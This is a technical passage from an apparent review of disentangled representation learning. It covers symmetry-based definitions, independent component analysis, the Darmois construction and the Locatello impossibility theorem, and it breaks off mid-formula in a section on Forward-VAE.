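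For $N = 4$ there are 12 ways to split this group into two non-trivial subgroups, and only one of them separates position from colour. The abstract group structure doesn't distinguish that split from the others, because replacing $(1, 0)$ with $(1, 1)$ preserves all the rules of composition. The ambiguity also depends on the numbers of columns and colours. With three columns and four colours, the only such split is into position and colour.

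Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may decompose in ways that mix colour and position. They assume that the structure of the world determines a "natural" decomposition, which an agent could find through active perception, by acting and noticing what stays the same. Their example is gravity, which would help an agent separate vertical movements from horizontal ones. But gravity doesn't determine which horizontal axes to use, because it has the same effect whichever ones are chosen.

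What an agent discovers also depends on the actions it can take. If it can move an object and repaint it separately, it will discover that moving preserves colour. If every move also repaints the object, it will instead discover, just as reliably, that moving preserves $c - x$. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) links each action to the degrees of freedom it affects and derives conditions under which a set of actions leads to a disentangled code.

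Two weaker criteria do not settle the choice of decomposition. *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) proves that several groups acting on the data are the factors of one product action if and only if their actions commute. This rules out treating rotations about the three axes in space as separate factors, but it rules out no decomposition in the grid world, where all moves commute. In *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, the agent observes transitions without knowing how they decompose, and the method relies on inductive biases that favour block-diagonal matrices. But every move in the grid world also acts block by block on $(i^x, i^{c-x})$, so the block form alone can't separate position from colour either.

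Tonnaer and colleagues require the group and its decomposition as inputs to their learning method. They call this a relatively strong assumption, but argue that experts often know which factors are cyclic.

### When a cyclic group splits

Higgins and colleagues also remark that the cyclic group $C_N$ may split into smaller subgroups whenever $N$ is not prime. They give $N = 4$ as an example, but $C_4$ does not split this way, although $C_6$ does.

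With six columns, one subgroup contains the moves by zero or three columns and the other contains the moves by zero, two or four. They share only the identity, and combining their moves gives every move, so $C_6 = C_2 \times C_3$. The matching code is $(x \bmod 2,\ x \bmod 3)$. A move by three columns changes only the first entry, and a move by two changes only the second.

With four columns, the group is $C_4$, and its only subgroup besides the trivial one and the whole group is $\{e, r^2\}$. $C_4$ therefore doesn't split into a direct product, which needs two non-trivial subgroups that share only the identity. In general, $C_N$ splits exactly when $N$ has at least two different prime factors, so $C_8$ and $C_9$ don't split either.

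This slip doesn't damage the definition, but the corrected rule has the strange result that whether horizontal position can be split depends on the number of columns in the grid. With four columns it is one indivisible factor, but with six it can be two, one of which records whether the column is odd or even. Higgins and colleagues describe the extra subspaces from such a split as redundant, but with six columns both factors are needed to identify the column.

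### Codes that lose or mix information

In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) argue that a constant code can pass the symmetry definition because the definition has a counterpart of modularity but doesn't require the code to preserve the factors' values. They propose two repairs. The first requires the action on the codes to be *faithful*, meaning that different group elements act differently. This excludes the trivial action, but a code of all zeros still passes because the action can be faithful on points that never occur as codes. The second, stronger repair requires a decoding map that recovers the original factors from the code, which rules out the code of all zeros.

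The definition also does not constrain properties that no element of the group changes. Suppose the object is either a square ($s = 0$) or a triangle ($s = 1$), and no move turns one into the other. With four columns, the code $(x + 4s,\ y,\ c)$ gives every state a different value and satisfies all three conditions, but its first entry depends on both column and shape. Tonnaer and colleagues therefore extend their method to separate symmetric properties from the others.

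### Actions that do not form a group

Irreversible actions, such as eating an item, cannot belong to a symmetry group. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, extend the definition to such cases. They describe a world as a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. They treat two sequences of actions as the same if both have the same result from every state.

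They prove that the actions form a group exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that undoes it from all states. In a 2×2 grid that wraps around, the agent has four distinct moves, including doing nothing. If a wall blocks one passage and walking into it has no effect, there are 26. The agent can still return from anywhere it goes, but a step right has no effect on one side of the wall and moves the agent on the other, so no single action undoes it in both cases. These 26 moves form a *monoid*, which follows the rules of a group except that its elements need not have inverses.

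The wall also stops horizontal and vertical moves from commuting. If the agent starts to the left of the wall, stepping right and then up leaves it in the left column, while stepping up and then right takes it to the right column. This example contradicts Dean and colleagues, who list the algebra of this world as commutative.

Their extension keeps the equivariance equation, $f(a \cdot w) = a \cdot f(w)$, because it doesn't require $a$ to have an inverse. It also applies the splitting condition to parts of any such algebra. An irreversible action is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But column and row are still inseparable in the world with the wall, because whether a horizontal step works depends on the row. Most people would still call them two separate factors.

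The algebra also depends on how one models forbidden actions. If walking into the wall is treated as impossible, rather than as an action with no effect, the grid's algebra grows from 26 elements to 59, and some pairs of actions can no longer be composed. In a world with an item to eat, the same change shrinks the algebra from 64 elements to 20.

Dean and colleagues conclude that each part of a disentangled code has its own equivariance condition, so different algorithms could learn different parts. They assume that the encoder splits into parts, which isn't true for codes such as $x + 4s$, and that the agent observes the whole state. Occlusion, where two states look the same, remains an open problem in their framework, as do continuous actions and changes that the agent doesn't cause.

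### Independence of the code

An older definition requires the entries of the code to be statistically independent. *L-VAE* (2025) still uses a definition of this kind, in which independent Gaussian sources generate the data and each source should have its own subspace of the code.

In the example with position and colour, the mixed code satisfies the independence requirement. If column and colour are independent and all their values are equally likely, then each of the four values of $c - x \bmod 4$ is equally likely whatever the column, so the entries of $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ are independent, just like those of $(x, c)$.

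If the factors are related, independence can favour the wrong code. Suppose an object in column $x$ has colour number $x$ with probability 0.7 and each of the other colours with probability 0.1. Position and colour are dependent, so $(x, c)$ fails the independence test. But the difference $c - x$ is 0 with probability 0.7 in every column, so the mixed code passes. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) also notes that reducing dependence doesn't guarantee better disentanglement. It proposes comparing pairs of samples instead, so that changes in the same factor shift the code similarly and changes in different factors shift it differently.

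Zhang and Sugiyama consider a finer condition for noisy encoders, that the parts of the code be independent once the true factors are known. Correlation between the factors does not violate this condition, though it can violate a requirement of zero total correlation. The condition is necessary for modularity but not sufficient, since every noise-free code satisfies it, even one that mixes the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama also note that measures based on mutual information assume a fixed distribution of factors, though that distribution may differ between training and use.

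### Robustness to interventions

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define disentanglement first for the process that generates the data. The factors $G_1, \dots, G_K$ together produce the observation, and none of them causes another, though they may be correlated through a common cause. For example, a 3D printer may print certain shapes only in some colours, even though shape doesn't cause colour. Age and grey hair could not both be factors, because ageing turns hair grey.

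A part of the code is robust if it stays the same when someone sets the other factors from outside. To test whether coordinate $Z_l$ encodes factor $G_i$ alone, one compares two averages:

$$d\Big(\mathbb{E}[Z_l \mid do(G_i = g_i)],\ \ \mathbb{E}[Z_l \mid do(G_i = g_i,\ G_J = g_J)]\Big).$$

Here $G_J$ stands for all the other factors, $d$ is a distance, and $do$ means that someone sets the value rather than selecting the cases where it occurs. If the distance is zero for every choice of $g_i$ and $g_J$, nothing except $G_i$ affects the coordinate's average value. Suter and colleagues turn the largest deviations into a score between 0 and 1.

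The code $(x, c)$ passes even when colour depends on column, because moving an object by hand doesn't repaint it. The second entry of the mixed code fails, because moving an object with colour 3 from column 0 to column 3 changes that entry from 3 to 0. Suter and colleagues found a less obvious failure in a VAE variant trained on images of simple shapes. One coordinate followed the size of the shape almost linearly and did well on two existing scores, but changes in position or orientation could still shift it considerably.

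Robustness alone doesn't guarantee that a coordinate carries information, since a constant coordinate never changes. Under the causal definition, observations also don't determine the factors. Data in which colour tends to follow column fit a process with correlated factors $x$ and $c$ and a process with independent factors $x$ and $c - x$ equally well. An intervention can distinguish them, because moving the object leaves its colour unchanged in the first process but changes it in the second. Active perception also relies on evidence from interventions.

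### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide disentanglement into two properties of a decoder $g$. They imagine an ideal encoder $e^*$ that reads the true factors from any image. A set of coordinates $z_I$ is *consistent* with the factors in $I$ if those factors stay the same whenever $z_I$ does:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})\big) - e^*_I\big(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})\big) \Big\|^2 = 0.$$

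In this formula, $z_{\setminus I}$ and $z'_{\setminus I}$ are two independent draws of the remaining coordinates, given $z_I$. The set $z_I$ is *restricted* to the factors in $I$ if changing $z_I$ alone never changes any other factor. It disentangles those factors if it has both properties.

In the mixed code, each latent has only one of the two properties. The decoder sets the column to $z_1$ and the colour to $z_1 + z_2 \bmod 4$. Fixing $z_1$ fixes the column, so $z_1$ is consistent with position, but changing $z_1$ also changes the colour, so it is not restricted to position. Changing $z_2$ affects only the colour, so $z_2$ is restricted to colour, but it is not consistent with colour because the colour can still vary with $z_1$ when $z_2$ is fixed.

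This pattern follows from the general rule that $z_I$ is consistent exactly when the remaining coordinates are restricted. Shu and colleagues also prove that if each individual coordinate is consistent with its factor, then each is also restricted, and vice versa. Either condition is therefore enough to make the whole code disentangled.

The two properties are easy to confuse because trained models tend to have both or neither. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, training each one for only one of the properties on particular factors, and found that the two properties were still strongly correlated. No theorem implies this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' inductive biases. They also found some models from Locatello's large experiment that had one property without the other for object colour.

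Because the draws are conditional on the fixed coordinates, the factors may be correlated, as in Suter's definition, but no one has to set their values from outside. A separate requirement, that the decoder reproduce the distribution of the data exactly, rules out uninformative codes. Under Shu and colleagues' assumptions, that requirement makes the relation between codes and factors reversible, so a coordinate can't record only a person's age group when the true factor is the exact age.

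### Recovering a given list of factors

Most proofs about identifiability use the definition from the latent-variable picture, in which every learned coordinate is a reversible function of one true factor, in any order. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) expresses it with an *entanglement graph*, which records which true factors affect which learned coordinates. As matrices, the graphs of $(x, c)$ and $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ are

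$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As in the Jacobian test, the mixed code fails because its second coordinate depends on both factors.

This criterion rejects linear mixtures, which the symmetry definition allows. It also rejects the circular code $(i^x, i^c)$ when each real number counts as a coordinate, because two numbers then encode one factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses a more flexible version, in which each component of the code can have several dimensions and capture a group of factors, as long as no factor affects more than one component. A local form requires this only in a neighbourhood of each point.

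The recovery definition is more permissive about rotation than the symmetry definition. Suppose a graphics program takes three angles as separate inputs, and each orientation in the dataset comes from only one set of angles. A code that returns the three angles is then disentangled under the recovery definition, but under the symmetry definition the three angles belong to a single factor.

Zhang and Sugiyama arrive at nearly the same criterion by comparing definitions using category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the maps between them. They argue that disentanglement consists of two properties, modularity and explicitness. A code is modular if each part depends on only one factor, so that $m(y) = (m_1(y_1), \dots, m_n(y_n))$, where $m$ maps the factors $y$ to the code. It is explicit if some function can recover all the factors from it. Unlike Ridgeway and Mozer, they don't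 require this function to be linear.

Neither property is enough alone, because a constant code is modular but preserves no information, and a rotated code preserves all the information but can mix the factors. Requiring that each factor can be read from its own part of the code isn't enough either, because every part could store a copy of all the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if a code is modular and preserves the factors, each factor can be recovered from its own part. The two properties still allow a harmless kind of redundancy. The code $((x, x), c)$ has both, but editing only one copy of $x$ gives a code that corresponds to no state.

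The table compares the definitions on the same world, with four columns and four colours.

| Definition | $(x,\ c)$ | $(x,\ c - x \bmod 4)$ | Constant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, with subgroups from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry, with subgroups from $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ | no | yes | yes |
| Independence, when colour is unrelated to column | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence, when colour tends to follow column | no | yes | yes |
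| Robustness to interventions | yes | no | yes |
| Consistency and restrictiveness, with matching data distribution | yes | no | no |
| Recovery up to reordering and relabelling | yes | no | no |
| Modularity with recoverable factors | yes | no | no |

The last four rows agree about the first two codes because those definitions all use column and colour as the factors. If someone listed column and $c - x$ as the factors instead, the answers for these two codes would swap in all four rows. Some theories are meant to avoid the need for such a list. They define factors by their effects on the observation, for example by requiring each factor to move the image in a direction perpendicular to the others.

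## Why can unlabelled data not reveal the factors?

Suppose a model receives unlabelled pictures generated from statistically independent factors. Searching for a code whose coordinates are also independent will recover the factors if the function that turns factors into pictures is linear and at most one factor has a Gaussian distribution. If that function can be any nonlinear function and the factors vary continuously, there are always codes with independent coordinates that mix the factors, and no amount of unlabelled data can rule them out.

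### Linear mixtures

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. The standard example is a room where two people speak at once and two microphones record them. In the linear version, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices:

$$x = As.$$

Here $s$ contains the two voices at one moment, $x$ contains the two recordings, and $A$ is an invertible matrix of weights. The listener knows only $x$.

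Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then any invertible matrix $B$ that makes the coordinates of $Bx$ independent recovers the sources up to order and scale. $BA$ then has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so the recovered sources pass the Jacobian test for a disentangled code.

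A linear transformation called *whitening* makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe this as solving half of the problem. With $n$ sources, $A$ has $n^2$ unknown entries. After whitening, only an orthogonal matrix remains unknown, which rotates or reflects space without stretching it. This matrix has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, so with two sources only one angle is left to find.

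Independence can determine that angle. If both sources are uniform, their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. At the diamond's right-hand corner, the second coordinate must be zero, whereas in the middle it can take a wide range of values. Only rotations that turn the diamond back into an upright square make the coordinates independent.

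A short calculation, adapted from a proof in the 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues, shows why Gaussian sources are the exception. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the logarithms of the two sources' densities, and assume that they are smooth. Rotate the sources by an angle $\theta$ to get $y_1$ and $y_2$. If these are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of $y_1$ plus a function of $y_2$, so its mixed derivative is zero:

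$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(y_1, y_2)}{\partial y_1\, \partial y_2} = \cos\theta \sin\theta\, \big(q_1''(s_1) - q_2''(s_2)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2.$$

If $\cos\theta\sin\theta = 0$, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise, $q_1''$ and $q_2''$ must equal the same constant everywhere. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only Gaussian distributions have log densities of that shape. A rotation can therefore mix the sources undetected only if both are Gaussian. For densities that are not smooth, the condition follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) describes this theorem as central to ICA.

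Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right).$$

The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so every rotation leaves it unchanged and the data contain no information about the angle. Independent component analysis (ICA) can still recover a single Gaussian source, because there is no other Gaussian source for it to mix with. If there are several, ICA can recover all the non-Gaussian sources, but the Gaussian ones remain mixed with one another.

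The rule also depends on the sources being fully independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that when they meet only a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to recover them.

### Nonlinear mixtures and the Darmois construction

In *nonlinear ICA*, the data are $x = f(s)$, where $s$ are the true sources and $f$ can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that without further limits on $f$ there are always infinitely many solutions. The usual reference is their 1999 journal paper, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness results*. A solution that fits the data perfectly but mixes the true sources is called a *spurious solution*.

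One way to build such a solution goes back to Darmois in 1952. It turns any two continuous variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ into independent ones, however strongly they are related:

1. Replace $x_1$ by its percentile, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$.
2. Replace $x_2$ by its percentile among cases with the same $x_1$, so that $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$.

If $x_1$ is a person's height and $x_2$ their weight, then $y_2$ is their weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so knowing someone's height gives no information about $y_2$, even though tall people tend to be heavier.

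The result can mix the true sources. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data are $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$. When $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$, the two steps give

$$y_1 = \frac{(s_1 + s_2)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}.$$

The sources $(0.2, 0.6)$ become $(0.32, 0.25)$. If the first source rises to 0.4 and the second stays the same, the result is $(0.5, 0.4)$, so both outputs change. This mixture is linear and its sources are uniform, so linear ICA would have recovered the sources. The spurious solution appears only because the search now includes nonlinear functions.

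With more variables, each step takes the percentile of the next variable among cases that agree on all the earlier ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the order of the variables is arbitrary and that a different order gives a different solution. One can also transform the data before applying the construction, so almost any function of the data can serve as the first "source". *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component. In image data, for example, the brightness of one pixel could count as a factor.

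Assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer helps. The outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uniform, and stretching each one separately can give it any continuous distribution. A spurious solution can therefore match the distributions of the true sources exactly.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) traces a second construction to the same 1999 paper. This construction starts from the true sources instead of the data and applies a function $m$ that mixes them but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The mixing functions $f$ and $f \circ m$ then produce the same distribution of data from the same distribution of sources. The impossibility theorem for disentangled representations uses a function of this kind.

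### The theorem and its proof

Locatello and colleagues proved the following result.

**Theorem 1.** Let $d > 1$, and let $z$ have any distribution $P$ with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^d p(z_i)$. Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions $f: \mathrm{supp}(z) \to \mathrm{supp}(z)$ such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

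and

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for all } u \in \mathrm{supp}(z).$$

The support, $\mathrm{supp}(z)$, is the set of values that $z$ can take, and a bijective function is one that can be reversed. The condition on the derivatives describes complete entanglement, meaning that every new coordinate changes with each old one, except perhaps on a set of points with zero volume. The other condition means that $z$ and $f(z)$ have the same distribution.

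The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $g_i(v) = P(z_i \le v_i)$. Because the factors are independent, the results are independent uniform variables.
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian one with $h_i(v) = \psi^{-1}(v_i)$, where $\psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entry. This mixes all the coordinates, but they remain independent standard Gaussians.
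4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which gives every coordinate its original distribution again.

The complete function is

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\Big(h^{-1}\big(A\, h(g(u))\big)\Big).$$

All the mixing comes from $A$, because the other steps treat each coordinate separately. Let $t = h(g(u))$ be the Gaussian values before the multiplication and $w = At$ the values after it, and let $\varphi$ be the standard Gaussian density. The chain rule then gives

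$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{p_j(u_j)}{\varphi(t_j)} \cdot \frac{\varphi(w_i)}{p_i(f_i(u))}.$$

Both fractions are positive for almost every $u$, so the derivative can be zero only if $A_{ij}$ is zero.

It remains to find suitable matrices. In two dimensions, any rotation will do unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. For any number of dimensions, Locatello and colleagues use a *Householder transformation*, which reflects space in the plane perpendicular to a unit vector $v$:

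$$A = I - 2vv^T, \qquad v_1 = \sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{d-1}} \ \text{ for } i \ge 2.$$

The number $\alpha$ can be anything between 0 and 0.5. The diagonal entries of $A$ are $1 - 2v_i^2$ and the others are $-2v_iv_j$. (The published proof omits the 2 in the off-diagonal entries, which does not affect the argument.) An entry would be zero only if some $v_i$ were 0 or $\sqrt{1/2}$, and the choice of $\alpha$ excludes both. With three factors and $\alpha = 1/3$, the matrix is

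$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix and therefore a different $f$, so the family is infinite.

### Two uniform factors and a 30-degree rotation

Suppose an object's position and colour are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first step of the proof then changes nothing. For the third, take the rotation by 30 degrees,

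$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An object with position 0.5 and colour 0.9 has the Gaussian values $(0, 1.282)$, because half of a standard Gaussian distribution lies below 0 and 90% below 1.282. The rotation turns these into $(-0.641, 1.110)$. About 26.1% of the distribution lies below $-0.641$ and 86.6% below 1.110, so the new code is $(0.261, 0.866)$. The table gives the same calculation for four objects.

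| Position and colour | As Gaussian values | After the rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.282) | (−0.641, 1.110) | (0.261, 0.866) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.282, 0) | (1.110, 0.641) | (0.866, 0.739) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.282, 1.282) | (0.469, 1.751) | (0.680, 0.960) |

The first two rows differ only in colour, and the first and third differ only in position, but in each case both coordinates of the new code change. Over the whole dataset, however, the new codes fill the unit square as evenly as the old ones. For example, 10% of objects have a colour above 0.9, and 10% have a second coordinate above 0.9 in the new code, although they are not all the same objects.

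Rotating the square directly would not work, because its corners would stick out of the original square and the coordinates would become dependent. Linear ICA relies on this kind of evidence of a rotation. Converting the coordinates to Gaussian variables first removes that evidence, because rotating these variables leaves their distribution unchanged.

### What follows from the theorem

For any generative model with independent, continuous factors $z$, one can now construct another with factors $\hat z = f(z)$. Its decoder first applies $f^{-1}$ to recover $z$ and then does whatever the original decoder did. In the example, the original model draws the picture of an object with position 0.5 and colour 0.9 from the latent values $(0.5, 0.9)$, and the other model draws the same picture from $(0.261, 0.866)$. Both models draw their latent variables from the same distribution, and both produce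 every picture equally often:

$$P(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz = \int p(x|\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z.$$

Suppose a learning method returns a code with position in one coordinate and colour in the other. This code is disentangled with respect to $z$. But if the pictures came from the model with factors $\hat z$, changing $\hat z_1$ alone would change both position and colour, so the same code would be entangled. A method that receives only pictures gets the same data in both cases, so it cannot succeed in both.

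More data would not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the method knows $P(x)$ exactly. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification approach the best possible accuracy as the dataset grows.

A penalty on total correlation cannot distinguish the two models either, because the total correlation of both $z$ and $\hat z$ is zero. The ambiguity is especially easy to see in the usual VAE, whose prior is already a standard Gaussian. If the latent variables are rotated directly and the decoder undoes the rotation, the model generates the same distribution of images. The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues criticises VAEs and adversarial networks for bringing back this old problem of Gaussian sources. However, a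 VAE's training objective also depends on its encoder, and this dependence may favour one rotation over another.

The theorem concerns the strict definition, in which each coordinate depends on one factor. The symmetry definition allows linear mixing, so a rotated code of Gaussian factors can still satisfy it. But rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also preserves the Gaussian distribution, and it bends the straight lines along which the code moves when a single factor changes. The new code therefore fails the symmetry definition as well.

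### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method works for every generative model. For each pair of equivalent models, a method must fail on at least one, but it may succeed on the other. If real data mostly come from the kind of model a method is biased towards, the method can work in practice.

Nonlinear ICA already had such successes. In an experiment from the 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues, a small neural network with random weights mixed eight sources into 20 signals, with some added noise. Linear ICA recovered the sources poorly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels (the signal had about 1.2 times the power of the error). A method that fitted a neural network to the mixed signals, without observing the sources, reached 17.3 decibels, or about 54 times the power of the error. This method was given the number of sources and was designed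 to fit the kind of mixing function used. The spurious solutions existed for these data too, but the method did not return one.

The theorem applies only to factorised priors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for others. The Darmois construction supports this because it can turn dependent latent variables into independent uniform ones. One can then mix these and reverse the construction. Gresele and colleagues conclude that no fixed prior, factorised or not, is enough for identifiability if the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

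The theorem also requires a density, so it does not cover discrete factors, such as the columns of the grid world. For these, independence can sometimes be enough to identify the factors. Suppose two binary factors take the value 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, and each combination produces its own picture. The four pictures then have probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. Only one labelling with two independent bits fits these probabilities, apart from swapping the bits or exchanging 0 and 1. If both probabilities are 0.5, the four pictures are equally common, and a labelling that mixes the factors fits just as well. This exception offers little help on the standard benchmarks because their factors are discrete but uniformly distributed, as Locatello (2021) acknowledges in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*.

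### Why both the model and the data need a bias

A bias in the model determines which of the equally well-fitting solutions it learns. The assumption about the data is that this solution matches the true factors.

Suppose a model is not biased towards either of the codes $z$ and $\hat z$. Even if the true factors are $z$, training may end with either code, depending on chance events such as the random starting weights. Adding a bias towards $z$ makes every run end with $z$, but this is the wrong code if the true factors are $\hat z$.

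For example, Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposed choosing the solution whose mixing function is as close as possible to linear. This preference narrows the set of solutions, but it recovers the true sources only if the real mixing function is nearly linear.

We cannot tell from the pictures alone whether such an assumption is correct, because they have the same distribution under both models. The evidence must come from elsewhere, such as labels, knowledge of how the data arose, or experiments in which someone changes one factor and observes the result. Locatello and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state their inductive biases explicitly, and in the same paper tested how well the biases of existing methods work.

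### Was the result already known?

Researchers in nonlinear ICA had known for decades that independence does not determine the sources. Zhang and Chan called this "well known" in 2008. In a 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues described the theorem by Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation on the Darmois construction. Locatello and colleagues themselves cited the 1999 paper and wrote that their result was perhaps unsurprising.

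In his doctoral thesis, Locatello lists four technical differences between the theorem and the 1999 paper. The theorem allows noise in the step from latent variables to observations. It also allows the observations and latent variables to have different numbers of dimensions, which matters for images, where a few factors may determine thousands of pixels. It covers every prior with a factorised density. Finally, its construction maps one set of latent variables to another, whereas the earlier one maps observations to latent variables.

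The last difference applies to the Darmois construction but not to the other construction that Buchholz and colleagues trace to the 1999 paper, since that one also maps sources to sources. Going from noiseless data to noisy, high-dimensional data is also a small step, because once two sets of latent variables have the same distribution, any decoder for one can be turned into a decoder for the other.

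According to Locatello, the more important difference is that the theorem guarantees complete entanglement, while the Darmois construction alone does not. Suppose the data are $x_1 = s_1$ and $x_2 = s_1 + s_2$. The percentile of $x_1$ depends only on $s_1$, and among cases with the same $s_1$, the percentile of $x_2$ depends only on $s_2$. The construction therefore recovers the true sources, up to relabelling each one. Theorem 1 provides a completely entangled alternative for every generative model it covers, including this one.

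The mathematics was therefore old, but the theorem applied it to the models and the notion of disentanglement that researchers were using in 2018. Methods such as FactorVAE encouraged independent latent variables in the hope of separating the factors. The theorem showed that when these methods did separate the factors, independence could not be the reason.

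## Can an agent discover the symmetries by acting?

The symmetry definition has a problem similar to the one the impossibility theorem raises for latent variables. Still pictures don't show how a world's symmetries act, even if every state can be read off them. An agent can learn this by taking actions and recording the results. Whether it can also find the right way to split the symmetries into subgroups depends on which actions it can take.

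### The same pictures from different worlds

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an agent that can change colour. In one world, the action "next colour" turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, it turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. Both worlds have the same three states and the same symmetry group, $C_3$, and can produce the same pictures. The assumption that "next colour" leads from a model's code for red to its code for green is correct only in the first world.

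Their theorem generalises the example. If a code and a rule for how the group acts on it are equivariant in one world, there are other worlds with the same states, group and pictures in which they are not. The proof reorders the states that a symmetry visits along an axis, and a set of unordered pictures contains no information about that order.

The theorem also gives a minimum number of such worlds, $n \cdot m! - 1$, where $n$ is the number of subgroups and $m$ is the smallest number of values that any factor takes. This count is too high. For a single axis with three colours, it gives five other worlds. But three colours have only two cyclic orders, so there is only one other world, which is all the argument needs.

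With three colours, the ambiguity matters little, because reversing the order only swaps "next" and "previous". A code that places the colours around a circle still works, but the rotations go the other way. The order can matter more with four colours. The code $i^c$ places colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 at $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$. If the true order is 0, 2, 1, 3, a step must take $1$ to $-1$ and $-1$ to $i$. No matrix can do this, because a matrix that takes $1$ to $-1$ must take $-1$ to $1$. Pictures alone therefore don't determine which codes are linearly disentangled. Under the general definition, which accepts any rule, the code $(x, y, c)$ is disentangled whatever the order along each axis, and only the rule remains unknown.

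In the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, two sets of latent variables explain the same pictures, and a code that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. Here the ambiguity remains even when the latent variables are known completely, because a table of every picture's column, row and colour does not show what each action does. This ambiguity also affects discrete factors, which the theorem does not cover. A single *transition*, which consists of an action and the observations before and after it, is enough to tell the two three-colour worlds apart.

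Pictures can contain hints about the order of states, because a disc in one position overlaps with the same disc one step away. Quessard and colleagues removed this hint by replacing each picture with a list of zeros and a single 1 that marked the disc's position, so any two positions look equally different. Two VAE-based methods that had arranged the pictures in a grid found no structure in these lists. A method that learned from transitions still recovered the grid, including its wrap-around.

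### Forward-VAE and its action matrices

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues experimented with a disc that moves up, down, left or right and, when it crosses an edge, reappears at the opposite one. A linear code for this world needs four real dimensions, because each of the two cyclic coordinates is represented by rotation in a plane.

Their model, Forward-VAE, is a VAE with four latent dimensions and a trainable matrix $A(a)$ for each of the four actions. The encoder computes codes $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ for the pictures before and after an action $a_t$. Training adds a penalty to the usual VAE objective for failing to predict the later code:

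$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \big\| A(a_t)\, z_t - z_{t+1} \big\|^2.$$

For a horizontal step, the matrix has the form

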